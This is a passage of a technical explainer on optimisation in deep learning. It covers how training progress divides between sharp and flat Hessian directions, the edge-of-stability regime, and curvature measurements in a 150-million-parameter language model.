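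With exact gradients the ∓ terms are absent. If x and y both start at 1, x shrinks by 10 per cent per step and the gradient soon turns towards y. After 100 steps χ is about 0.03. With random batches, each step also moves x up or down by 1 per cent of y. These random moves balance the 10 per cent shrinkage when x is typically about 2.3 per cent of y. Even this small displacement makes the gradient along x about 23 times the gradient along y.

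Song and colleagues give the point (0.01, 0.5) as an example. The gradient there is (10, 0.5), so χ is 0.999. The flat direction accounts for 99.96 per cent of the squared distance to the minimum, so version (a) of the claim is true. It accounts for 71 per cent of the excess loss, so (b) is mostly true, but only 0.25 per cent of the squared gradient, so (c) is false. More training would not change these shares, because the noise keeps x in proportion to y. A χ near 1 therefore gives very little information about where the remaining error is.

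### Why the one-step estimate misleads

The expectation that dominant-only steps would work came from the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss over a single step. The first-order term is negative on average, and the second-order term is positive across the dominant subspace. Song and colleagues had used learning rates at which the loss fell almost steadily, which suggested that the first-order term was larger in magnitude.

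They explain the failure by comparing the loss to a valley, with steep walls along the dominant subspace and a floor that slopes gently down along some direction in the bulk. Noise pushes the parameters slightly up the wall, and the dominant part of the next step mostly undoes the push. Dominant-only training repeats this cycle without moving the parameters along the floor. As this explanation predicts, the parameters barely moved in full-batch training restricted to the dominant subspace.

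The quadratic expansion is exact for the two-parameter loss, so we can see which term causes the problem. The table shows the average effect of one noisy step from (0.01, 0.5).

| Part of the step | First-order term | Second-order term | Average change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp direction only (x) | −0.0100 | +0.0130 | +0.0030 |
| Flat direction only (y) | −0.000025 | about 0 | −0.000025 |

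By the first-order estimate, the sharp part of the step reduces the loss 400 times as much as the flat part. But the noise adds 0.0125 to the loss, which is nearly all of the second-order term along x and more than cancels the gain. On average, x grows when it is within about 0.0115 of the floor and shrinks when it is further away, so the two terms balance over many steps. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) analyses the step sizes at which this happens in a more general setting, and likewise finds that alignment corrects itself once it is high enough.

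The tiny gains along y, by contrast, add up. In 10,000 steps, y falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, and the loss along y falls from 0.125 to 0.017. With steps along x only, the loss would rise from 0.175 and level off at an average of about 0.19.

The two-parameter loss models bulk-only training less well. Starting from (0.01, 0.5), steps along y alone leave x unchanged, so the loss cannot fall below 0.05, whereas ordinary training takes it towards zero. Song and colleagues saw no such disadvantage in their networks. The difference probably comes from the noise in the toy loss, which fades as y shrinks. If the noise kept a constant size, ordinary training would also keep the loss along x at a constant average, and freezing x would make no difference on average.

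### Leaving out the sharpest directions from the start

If the sharp part of each step contributes no progress, leaving it out might allow a larger learning rate, as it does on a fixed quadratic. Without steps along the direction of curvature 10, gradient descent on the three-parameter bowl is stable at learning rates up to 2 instead of 0.2, and it can remove the error along the flat direction ten times as fast.

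Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, tried this on networks by taking bulk-only steps from the start of training. They recomputed the projection every ten steps, and found that updating it only every 100 steps made little difference. The method worked at small learning rates. With η = 0.01, a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached between 37.6 and 39.6 per cent test accuracy, depending on how many directions they removed, compared with 39.7 per cent for ordinary training.

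Training without the sharpest directions often failed at larger learning rates. With η = 0.05 and 20 directions removed, test accuracy was between 18 and 36 per cent, depending on the number of examples used to estimate the Hessian, while ordinary training again reached 39.7 per cent. The loss diverged in many runs.

The reason is that the Hessian changes during training. In ordinary training its largest eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, but in bulk-only training they kept rising, and the gradient grew with them instead of shrinking. Song and colleagues likewise found that, after their switch, sharpness rose faster than usual under bulk-only training and fell under dominant-only training. Jastrzębski and colleagues had also found that removing the top eigenvector led to a sharper region. So dominant steps limit the curvature even though they don't lower the loss. Song and colleagues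 suggest this is due to noise in those steps, which is known to move training towards flatter regions near a minimum.

Zakarin and Singh also varied when the switch happened. When they switched an MNIST network to dominant-only steps at step 30, the loss fell until about step 50 and then stalled. Bulk-only training was slower than dominant-only training during this early phase because the sharp directions account for most of the early progress, as they do on a quadratic bowl. Switching to bulk-only steps usually led to a lower final training loss than ordinary training, especially when the switch came within the first 30 steps.

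In another experiment, they trained for 6,000 ordinary steps, then continued with bulk-only steps, in some runs at a higher learning rate. The loss fell faster than under ordinary training at the same learning rate, but later became unstable. When they weighted the bulk and dominant parts separately, a larger bulk part gave lower training loss, but test accuracy was highest with a relatively larger dominant part. The directions that reduce training loss fastest are therefore not always the most useful for accuracy on new data.

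### Scaling the two parts separately

A less drastic option is to shrink the dominant part of each step and enlarge the bulk part. Jastrzębski and colleagues tried only the shrinking. They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01 and used one hundredth of that rate along the sharpest directions. After 50 epochs, validation accuracy was 69.3 per cent, against 63.0 per cent for ordinary training at the same η. Ordinary training with η = 0.1 reached 84.7 per cent, a much larger gain. They had deliberately chosen a low rate to study the effect, not to build a practical optimiser.

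Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this practical in *BSFA*, with a method that multiplies the dominant part of the update by α and the bulk part by γ. They first varied each factor separately on a small transformer. Changing α between 0.1 and 3 hardly affected the speed of training, but larger values caused more spikes in the loss. Raising γ to 3 made training much faster. Raising both to 3, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made training diverge.

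On a quadratic, this is a crude form of preconditioning. With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, the effective curvature halves along the dominant directions and quadruples along the rest, which reduces the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest by a factor of eight. The sharpest direction left in the bulk limits γ, since γη times its curvature must stay below 2.

Computing Hessian eigenvectors during training is slow. Zhou and colleagues instead stored recent updates and found the directions in which they varied most, reasoning that updates oscillate most along sharp directions. On the small transformer this took 0.12 seconds instead of 10.28, and the result closely matched the Hessian's top two eigenvectors. For larger models they applied the method to each block of parameters separately. The table gives the speed-ups they measured against tuned baselines.

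| Model and data | Baseline | Speed-up, counted in epochs or steps | Seconds per step, baseline and BSFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | SGD with momentum | 4× | not given |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | SGD with momentum | 4× | not given |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet-1k | AdamW | about 2× | 0.868 and 1.02 |
| LLaMA, 72 million parameters, WikiText-103 | AdamW | about 2× | 0.386 and 0.422 |
| LLaMA, 134 million parameters, OpenWebText | AdamW | about 2× | 1.86 and 2.12 |

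Training runs for the two image networks in the first rows used exact Hessian eigenvectors, which take longer to compute, so their fourfold speed-up in epochs would be smaller in hours. The other runs needed only modest extra time per step. With BSFA, the 72-million-parameter language model reached a validation loss of 2.49 in 5.9 hours, whereas AdamW took 10.7 hours to reach 2.54. BSFA raised peak memory from 10.2 to 18.2 gigabytes per GPU. A compressed version used 11.5 gigabytes and reached a loss of 2.54.

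These speed-ups are the most practical evidence that directions outside the dominant subspace determine how fast training goes. The test is not quite clean, because the large-model experiments use estimated subspaces and a modified optimiser, AdamMini, although Zhou and colleagues describe AdamMini alone as no better than AdamW. Training diverged when they did not apply the method to the normalisation layers, so its stability on language models depended on shrinking the dominant part of the update in those layers.

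### Momentum and Adam enlarge the bulk part

Song and colleagues found that the updates of SGD with momentum were only partly aligned with the dominant subspace (χ between 0.5 and 0.8), and Adam's updates were even less aligned (χ between 0.05 and 0.5). Keeping only the dominant part of these updates stalled training, as before.

To compare optimisers, they defined an effective learning rate for each subspace. For the bulk it is

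$$\eta_{\text{bulk}} = \frac{(\theta_t-\theta_{t+1})\cdot (I-P_k)\,g}{\|(I-P_k)\,g\|^2}$$

and the dominant rate has P_k in place of I − P_k. This is the learning rate at which plain gradient descent would move equally far along that part of the gradient. The table gives the average dominant and bulk rates, in that order, over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training.

| Optimiser | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Transformer, SST2 |
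|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 and 0.010 | 0.0010 and 0.0010 | 0.010 and 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0012 and 0.10 | 0.0010 and 0.010 | 0.0070 and 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.33 and 0.40 | 0.019 and 0.029 | 0.033 and 0.47 |
| Adam | 0.036 and 0.73 | 0.0046 and 0.080 | 0.0004 and 2.7 |

With β = 0.9, momentum raised the bulk rate about tenfold on two of the tasks and eightfold on the third, close to the tenfold speed-up that momentum gives in very flat directions of a quadratic. The dominant rate did not rise, presumably because successive steps across the valley cancel. Adam had a high bulk rate and a much lower dominant rate.

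On every task, optimisers with a higher bulk rate trained faster, while the dominant rate predicted speed poorly. This is a correlation across four optimisers that also differ in other ways, but it agrees with BSFA's experiments, which changed the bulk rate directly. The correlation also adds to the explanation of Adam's advantage on rare words.

### The bulk is not the same as the flattest directions

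These experiments show that, after the first few steps, progress does not happen in the handful of sharpest directions. They don't show which of the other directions matter, so they don't establish that the flattest ones set the pace. The bulk is everything outside the top k. The fully connected MNIST network has roughly 200,000 parameters, so removing 10 directions leaves more than 99.99 per cent of the directions, including the eleventh sharpest.

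*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) uses the word "bulk" in a different sense, and its results can look like a contradiction. Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with 4,810 parameters on small images of digits and computed how the final weights change when the starting weights change slightly. The matrix of these derivatives is the training Jacobian. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small differences between starting points.

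On a quadratic loss under gradient flow, the singular value for a direction with curvature λ is e^(−λτ). It is near 0 if training has removed the error along that direction and near 1 if the error is almost unchanged. In the digit network, about 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values were extremely close to 1, and Belrose and Scherlis call the span of those directions the bulk.

The earlier bowl with five eigenvalues shows how much the two meanings differ. The table describes it at τ = 10, with only the sharpest direction in the dominant subspace.

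| Curvature | In the Hessian's bulk? | Singular value of the training Jacobian | Share of current progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 | yes | 0.00005 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | yes | 0.37 | 94% |
| 0.01 | yes | 0.90 | 6% |
| 0.001 | yes | 0.99 | 0.07% |

Four of the five directions are in the Hessian's bulk, but only the last is clearly in the Jacobian's bulk. At this stage, restricting training to the Hessian's bulk would change nothing, whereas restricting it to the Jacobian's bulk would stop almost all progress.

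Belrose and Scherlis found an equivalent result in their network. Training restricted to the Jacobian's bulk made no progress unless they enlarged the subspace to about 4,000 directions, many of which training does change. Training in all directions except the bulk worked as well as ordinary training. Training was also effective when restricted to the roughly 300 directions along which it shrinks differences most.

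Changing the final weights along the Jacobian's bulk hardly affected predictions on test images, though it did affect predictions on white noise and on images with inverted colours. The loss on the data therefore seems to be nearly constant along most of these directions. Two runs from different random starting weights had similar bulks, and so did two runs with different labels, but a network trained on white-noise images had almost no bulk. The structure of the input data seems to determine the directions in which training barely moves the weights.

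Together, the two kinds of experiment fit the moving front better than the idea that the flattest direction sets the pace of training. A network makes most of its progress outside the few sharpest directions, but also outside a large set of directions along which training hardly moves the parameters. However, the experiments used different networks and different kinds of subspace. Song and colleagues recomputed their subspace at every step. Belrose and Scherlis fixed theirs in advance, using a Jacobian that depends on an entire earlier training run, and their network was very small, with 4,810 parameters.

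Training can work in a small subspace. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that trained ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. That subspace came from the path the weights had taken in ordinary training, not from the Hessian. In the two-parameter loss, the same procedure would pick a direction close to the y-axis, along the valley floor.

Curvature is therefore a questionable way to rank directions by importance. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns networks trained to satisfy physical equations, instead ranks Hessian eigenvectors by how much of the squared gradient lies along them. This ranking is only as reliable as the gradient estimate. In the two-parameter loss, it would put the flat direction first if the gradient were exact, but with random batches it would put the sharp direction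 first, and steps along that direction make no progress.

The projected-training experiments remove at most 20 of the sharpest directions, so they cannot show whether the pace of training depends on moderately flat directions or on the flattest ones. A more direct test would divide the Hessian's bulk into bands of curvature and train in each band separately.

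## Full-batch training at the largest stable step

On a quadratic loss, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is constant and limits the learning rate. When a neural network trains on all the data at every step, the learning rate often determines how large this eigenvalue, called the sharpness, becomes. The sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η, the stability limit for learning rate η, and then stays close to that value. The loss keeps falling even though the sharpest directions never converge.

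### Sharpness rises to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units each on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. At η = 2/600 the sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start, and never reached the limit of 600. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

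At η = 0.01 the limit on sharpness is 200. When the sharpness reached it, the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest eigenvector with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. On a quadratic the oscillations would keep growing, but in the network the loss began to fall again, with fluctuations from step to step, while the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

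The learning rate sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. In another run they cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again, stopping near the new limit of 300. With momentum, which raises the limit, the sharpness levelled off at the higher value.

The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, a transformer trained on WikiText-2, deep linear networks, and standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. The next few eigenvalues also rose until they levelled off near 2/η. So directions that start out fairly flat can become sharp, though these measurements don't show whether curvature also rises in the very flat directions.

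Training can be very slow if the learning rate η is small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit of 2/η. Under a numerical approximation of gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG network (a deep convolutional classifier) rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009, and training to 99 per cent accuracy would then take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the same network reached that accuracy in 329 steps.

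Setting η to one over the current sharpness, as is usually advised, also did badly. It did clearly worse than a learning rate fixed at one over the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often raised the loss from one step to the next.

The sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy data sets. With cross-entropy loss, it usually drops near the end of training because the loss, like the exponential loss, flattens as the classifier becomes confident. The rise in sharpness is still unexplained.

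### Why the oscillation stops growing

A loss with two parameters is enough to show what prevents divergence:

$$L(x,y) = -by + \tfrac12(\lambda_0 + ay)\,x^2, \qquad a, b > 0$$

It is a simplified form of an example from Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*. The loss slopes down along y, and moving down that slope raises the curvature along x, which is λ₀ + ay. Progressive sharpening is therefore built in. Gradient descent gives

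$$x_{t+1} = \bigl(1-\eta(\lambda_0+ay_t)\bigr)x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(b - \tfrac12 a x_t^2\right)$$

While x is small, y rises by about ηb per step and the curvature rises with it. Once the curvature passes 2/η, the factor multiplying x is below −1, so x flips sign at every step and grows in magnitude. But a larger x² slows the rise of y, and when x² exceeds 2b/a, y falls until the curvature is below 2/η and x² has shrunk back below 2b/a. The two effects balance when x² = 2b/a and the curvature is exactly 2/η.

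With η = 0.01, λ₀ = 200, a = 10 and b = 0.1, the balance point is at |x| = 0.14. If |x| starts at a tenth of that and y at zero, the curvature climbs to about 202 while |x| grows to the balance point. Then |x| overshoots to about 0.36, the curvature drops to about 198, |x| shrinks back, and the cycle repeats. The quadratic model misses this cycle because it omits the cubic term ½ayx².

In a network, the gradient of the sharpness, ∇S, plays the role of the y direction. Damian and colleagues showed that an oscillation of size x along the sharpest eigenvector adds −½ηx²∇S to each step, which is a small gradient descent step on the sharpness. Gradient descent then stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

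Their theorem assumes that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising and that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit. It covers a limited number of steps, on the order of 100 for the numbers above. In experiments with fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, the predictions matched training well beyond that number of steps, and the swings settled near the balance point after a few cycles. They stopped each run when the second eigenvalue came close to the limit.

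The feedback restricts movement in only two directions, the sharpest eigenvector and the gradient of the sharpness, ∇S. Damian and colleagues use this to explain why large learning rates still speed up training at the edge of stability, since the parameters can move at full speed in every other direction. When they trained a ResNet18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, large fixed learning rates converged much faster than a rate set to one over the current sharpness, and generalised better.

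### The averaged path

Several eigenvalues usually sit at the limit together, and the swings along their eigenvectors affect one another, often chaotically. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) average the path over short stretches of training instead of following each swing. They derive a differential equation for this average, which they call a central flow.

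With one eigenvalue at the limit, write the parameters as an averaged point w plus a swing of size x along the sharpest eigenvector. The swing adds a large term to the gradient, but x is positive about as often as it is negative, so this term averages to zero. The push on the sharpness depends on x² and doesn't cancel. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged path follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,\,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

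Here t counts steps. The second formula gives the only value of σ² that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. In the two-parameter loss, this value is 2b/a, the balance found above. Substituting it into the first formula removes the part of the gradient along ∇S and leaves the rest unchanged. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. When several eigenvalues are at 2/η, a matrix replaces σ².

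They tested the equation on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and the second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout but moved far from gradient flow. The equation also predicted the average squared swing along each of three oscillating directions.

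The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is its agreement with experiments. The agreement gets worse at very large learning rates, and errors are more common with cross-entropy loss. The derivation applies only to full-batch training.

The loss never rises along the central flow. Each oscillating direction adds about σ²/η to the measured loss, and changes in this amount produce the bumps in the training curve. Most of the gradient at any step comes from the oscillation and cancels over time. Lasting progress comes from what remains after averaging out the oscillation and removing the component along ∇S.

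Because of this removal, the loss at any point falls no faster along the central flow than it would under gradient flow. The VGG network gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, although its two runs followed different paths. Gradient flow finished at a rescaled time of 14.9, whereas the run with η = 0.16 needed 329 steps, or a rescaled time of about 53 (329 × 0.16). Its steps were about 180 times as long as the largest stable one, but it reduced the number of steps by a factor of only 50.

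### What remains along the flat direction

Adding a third parameter, z, with a low curvature of 1 tests the claim at the edge of stability. This adds ½z² to the loss, and with η = 0.01 each step shrinks z by 1 per cent, regardless of x. The table compares z with x when x is at its balance point and the curvature along x is 200.

| Flat direction's share of the total for x and z | z = 1 | z = 0.1, after 229 more steps |
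|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 98% | 33% |
| Loss | 20% | 0.2% |
| Squared gradient | 0.1% | 0.001% |

These shares grow towards 100 per cent on an ordinary bowl, but here they fall because z converges and x does not. So versions (a), (b) and (c) of the claim all end up false for the parameters at any single step. All three are true on the averaged path, where x is zero and the only remaining error is along z.

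If the learning rate η drops from 0.01 to 0.005, the product of η and the curvature along x becomes 1, and the next step completely removes the oscillation along x. That step lowers the measured loss by 2, though z hardly moves. A sudden drop in the loss after a cut in the learning rate can therefore come from the sharp directions, even when the flat directions set the long-run pace.

The learning rate also sets the ratio of the curvature in the sharpest direction to that in the flat one. At η = 0.01, the curvature along x settles at 200 times that along z. At η = 0.02, it would settle at 100 times, and z would converge twice as fast. But the lower curvature would require y to be 10 units further back, where the term −by is higher by 1. A larger learning rate moves the parameters faster but confines them to a smaller region, which may exclude points with lower loss.

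The edge-of-stability experiments show that lasting progress happens outside the oscillating directions. Like the projected-training experiments, they do not show that it happens along the flattest directions.

### Measuring curvature in language models

Adam rescales each parameter's step, so the curvatures that matter are those of the Hessian rescaled in the same way. For Adam without momentum, Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the averaged path also drifts towards regions of lower curvature, where the optimiser can take larger steps. Checking this in a large language model is difficult because finding the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products.

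Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, use a quantity called critical sharpness, which takes less computation to measure. They find the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss, and define critical sharpness as 2/η_c. To find η_c, they double or halve a first guess until they have bracketed it, then narrow the bracket by repeated bisection. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

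If the loss is locally quadratic and the optimiser is plain gradient descent, the result is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues,

$$\lambda_c \approx \frac{\sum_i g_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

where g_i is the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. Critical sharpness therefore depends on where the gradient lies as well as on how sharp the loss is. In the three-parameter example with z = 1, it is about 1 when x is negligible and about 200 when x is at its balance point, although the largest eigenvalue is close to 200 in both cases.

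Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same difference. In full-batch training, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the limit. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start. This fits the earlier finding that batch noise puts most of the gradient in the sharp directions well before training reaches the limit.

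Kalra and colleagues then trained small transformers with AdamW. For Adam, the limit is about (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) times 2/η, a factor of 19 at the common momentum setting β₁ = 0.9. The largest rescaled eigenvalue fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but was mostly slightly below the limit.

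They also measured critical sharpness in published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness dropped early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion tokens of more specialised data. The learning rate was falling for most of this time, which raised the limit, so we would expect sharpness to rise based on the small experiments. But a change in the gradient's direction could also raise critical sharpness, and the measurement gives no information about the flat end of the spectrum.

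Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested the limit more directly. At a checkpoint, they replaced the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at a range of learning rates, using the same batches each time. If the simulation stays bounded at the actual learning rate but diverges at a slightly higher one, training is at the edge of stability. In one run, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

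They applied the test to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. An earlier workshop abstract reported the same findings for models of up to 1.7 billion. The edge of stability was common, with three main exceptions:

- With small batches, the simulations stayed bounded at every learning rate tried after the early phase. The batch size at which the edge appeared differed between data sets, and was larger where training could use large batches without a higher final loss.
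- After the learning rate dropped, training left the edge. It sometimes returned as the curvature caught up, but not after a large enough drop.
- At very high peak learning rates, training went past the edge. With a peak of 0.04, the largest stable rate in the simulation averaged about a tenth of the actual one, and the final loss was worse.

The last exception shows a limit to how much a higher learning rate can speed up progress along the flat directions. The feedback that controls sharpness kept these runs from diverging, but they still trained inefficiently.

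Cai and colleagues found a second failure of the quadratic model, which occurs at any learning rate. The Hessian kept some negative eigenvalues throughout training. After warm-up, the most negative was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one, but the quadratic model has no minimum along directions of negative curvature, so simulated training on it eventually diverges. They had to add a small penalty on the distance from the checkpoint before they could test for the edge of stability. At these checkpoints, the quadratic model therefore predicts accelerating movement along the lowest-curvature direction, and the claim about slow convergence can apply only to directions with small positive curvature.

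The test also doesn't show what causes the instability. Meterez and colleagues point out that changing only the learning rate can't separate instability due to step length from instability due to batch noise. In their own tests, which also change the batch size, they find that small-batch training operates at a limit set mainly by noise.

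## A language model with 150 million parameters

Pretraining a language model produces the long, slow decline in loss that low-curvature directions are supposed to explain. But gradient noise from random batches can also flatten a loss curve. Meterez and colleagues measured the curvature of one language model's loss far enough into its flat directions to compare the two causes.

Their model is a transformer with 12 layers and 150 million parameters, or 168 million counting the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back. They trained it on 3 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Batches held 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences, so the same data took about 2.9 million, 46,000 or 2,900 steps. They used Adam and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. The rate rose during the first 10 per cent of each run, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of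 its peak.

### Training on a quadratic instead of the real loss

Meterez and colleagues saved the model at every 10 per cent of the run and built two simpler losses around the saved parameters. One replaces the network with its linear approximation but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other also replaces cross-entropy with a quadratic. They trained on each simpler loss for the next 10 per cent of the data, with the same optimiser state and learning rates as the real run, then measured the real network's loss at the resulting parameters.

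The quadratic uses the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian. Because cross-entropy is convex in the model's outputs, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so training on the quadratic can't diverge along a direction of negative curvature.

The table shows how long each approximation predicted the drop in loss to within 10 per cent, as a percentage of the whole run. The largest possible value is 10.

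| Batch size | Approximation | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 1 | Linearised network | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 64 | Linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Linearised network | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |

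A quadratic approximation made in the first half of training fails almost at once. One made at or after the 80 per cent mark predicts the loss for 5 to 10 per cent of the run. The linearised network usually stays accurate for longer, so some of the quadratic's error comes from the changing curvature of cross-entropy rather than from changes in the network's features.

The local models probably succeed late in training partly because the learning rate has fallen. On a standard cosine schedule it is about a fifth of its peak at the 80 per cent mark and an eighth at 90 per cent, so the parameters stay closer to the point of expansion. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the parameters, the local models tracked the real loss very poorly. The quadratic analysis is therefore most reliable for the last fifth of a run with a decaying learning rate.

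### Measuring the spectrum

Lanczos iteration estimates a matrix's eigenvalues using only matrix–vector products. It starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by the matrix, removes the part of the result along the starting vector, and rescales the rest to length 1. It repeats these steps with each new vector, removing the parts along all earlier vectors. After m products there are m mutually perpendicular vectors. The matrix restricted to their span is an m-by-m table with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. The eigenvalues of this table are easy to compute and serve as the estimates.

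Each of these eigenvalues, called a Ritz value, represents a group of eigenvalues of the full matrix. The group's size can be estimated from the random starting vector, which has, on average, the same squared length along every eigenvector. A group that accounts for 1 per cent of the vector's squared length therefore contains about 1 per cent of the eigenvalues, or about 1.7 million in this model.

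Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the curvature matrix amplifies its high-curvature components most, so the smallest eigenvalues are the last to be resolved. As a rule of thumb, m products resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest. Earlier measurements on large language models used 10 to 20 products, which resolve eigenvalues down to 1/400 of the largest at best. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200, which lowers the limit to about 1/1,400,000.

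The vectors lose accuracy after about 100 products unless the algorithm corrects each new vector against all the earlier ones. This correction required storing all 1,200 vectors, about 750 gigabytes, across 16 GPUs. Each product used 10 million tokens, and a repeat with 100 million gave nearly the same spectrum. The method also recovered the spectra of test matrices whose eigenvalues were known.

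### A head, a long tail and some negative curvature

At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum has a distinct head of large eigenvalues that ends near rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. Each token is a class in next-token prediction, so this matches the link between classes and sharp directions in image classifiers. The head's eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. At batch size 1,024, this pattern disappears. Meterez and colleagues attribute the change to Adam, which can rescale the unembedding layer more completely when its gradients are less noisy.

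Beyond the head, the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank. The exponent α is about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian, so between rank 100,000 and rank 10 million, curvature falls about 83-fold in the Gauss–Newton matrix and 20-fold in the Hessian. The tail's eigenvectors are spread across the layers roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each.

The tail has the same exponent at all three batch sizes, with or without Adam's rescaling. Adam can shift the whole tail up or down, but it does not narrow the range of curvatures within it. On a quadratic, directions far out in the tail would therefore still converge more slowly than directions nearer the head. The spectra also changed little between the middle and the end of training.

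Ten million directions are only about 6 per cent of the total. The comparison of tails does not cover the other 94 per cent, which are flatter still or have negative curvature.

In the Hessian as rescaled by Adam, some negative eigenvalues are as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. Cai and colleagues found only small negative eigenvalues after warm-up. Meterez and colleagues traced their outliers to the layer in each block that feeds the hidden neurons. They suspect that some neurons almost never activate, which leaves Adam dividing by numbers close to zero. The Gauss–Newton quadratic omits all negative curvature and still predicts the late loss, so the omitted part probably matters little over those stretches of training.

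### How much loss the tail holds

On a quadratic, the gradient along eigenvector i is g_i = λ_i c_i, so the excess loss along it is

$$\tfrac12\lambda_i c_i^2 = \frac{g_i^2}{2\lambda_i}$$

This formula estimates the remaining loss in each direction without requiring the minimum's location. To apply it, Meterez and colleagues ran Lanczos again, starting from the gradient instead of a random vector. The Ritz weights then show how the gradient's squared length is divided among groups of eigenvalues.

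At the end of training, the excess loss per direction fell with curvature rank i as i^(−β), with β between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian. If β were zero, the excess loss would be spread evenly across directions. If β is 0.15, the sharpest 100,000 directions account for only about 2 per cent of the excess loss in the first 10 million.

A loose form of version (b) therefore seems to hold here. The remaining excess loss is overwhelmingly in low-curvature directions, but it is spread across millions of them rather than concentrated in one. Much of the theory of power-law spectra assumes that β is above 1, but the measured values match the case of linear regression in which most of the loss is in the tail.

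### The floor set by gradient noise

Noise can stop the loss from falling even when no error is left to learn. Suppose the gradient from each random batch, measured along an eigenvector with curvature λ, equals λc plus an independent error ε with mean zero and variance s². A gradient descent step gives

$$c_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,c_t - \eta\,\varepsilon_t$$

Squaring and averaging removes the cross term, because ε is independent of c:

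$$\mathbb E[c_{t+1}^2] = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb E[c_t^2] + \eta^2 s^2$$

The average stops changing when the shrinkage balances the added noise. Since 1 − (1 − ηλ)² = ηλ(2 − ηλ), this happens at

$$\mathbb E[c^2] = \frac{\eta s^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}, \qquad \tfrac12\lambda\,\mathbb E[c^2] = \frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta\lambda)}$$

The right-hand expression is the noise floor, which is about ηs²/4 for small ηλ, so more steps at the same learning rate do not lower it. A smaller learning rate lowers it, and so do larger batches, which reduce s². Averaging the parameters over many steps also helps, because noise pushes them to both sides of the minimum.

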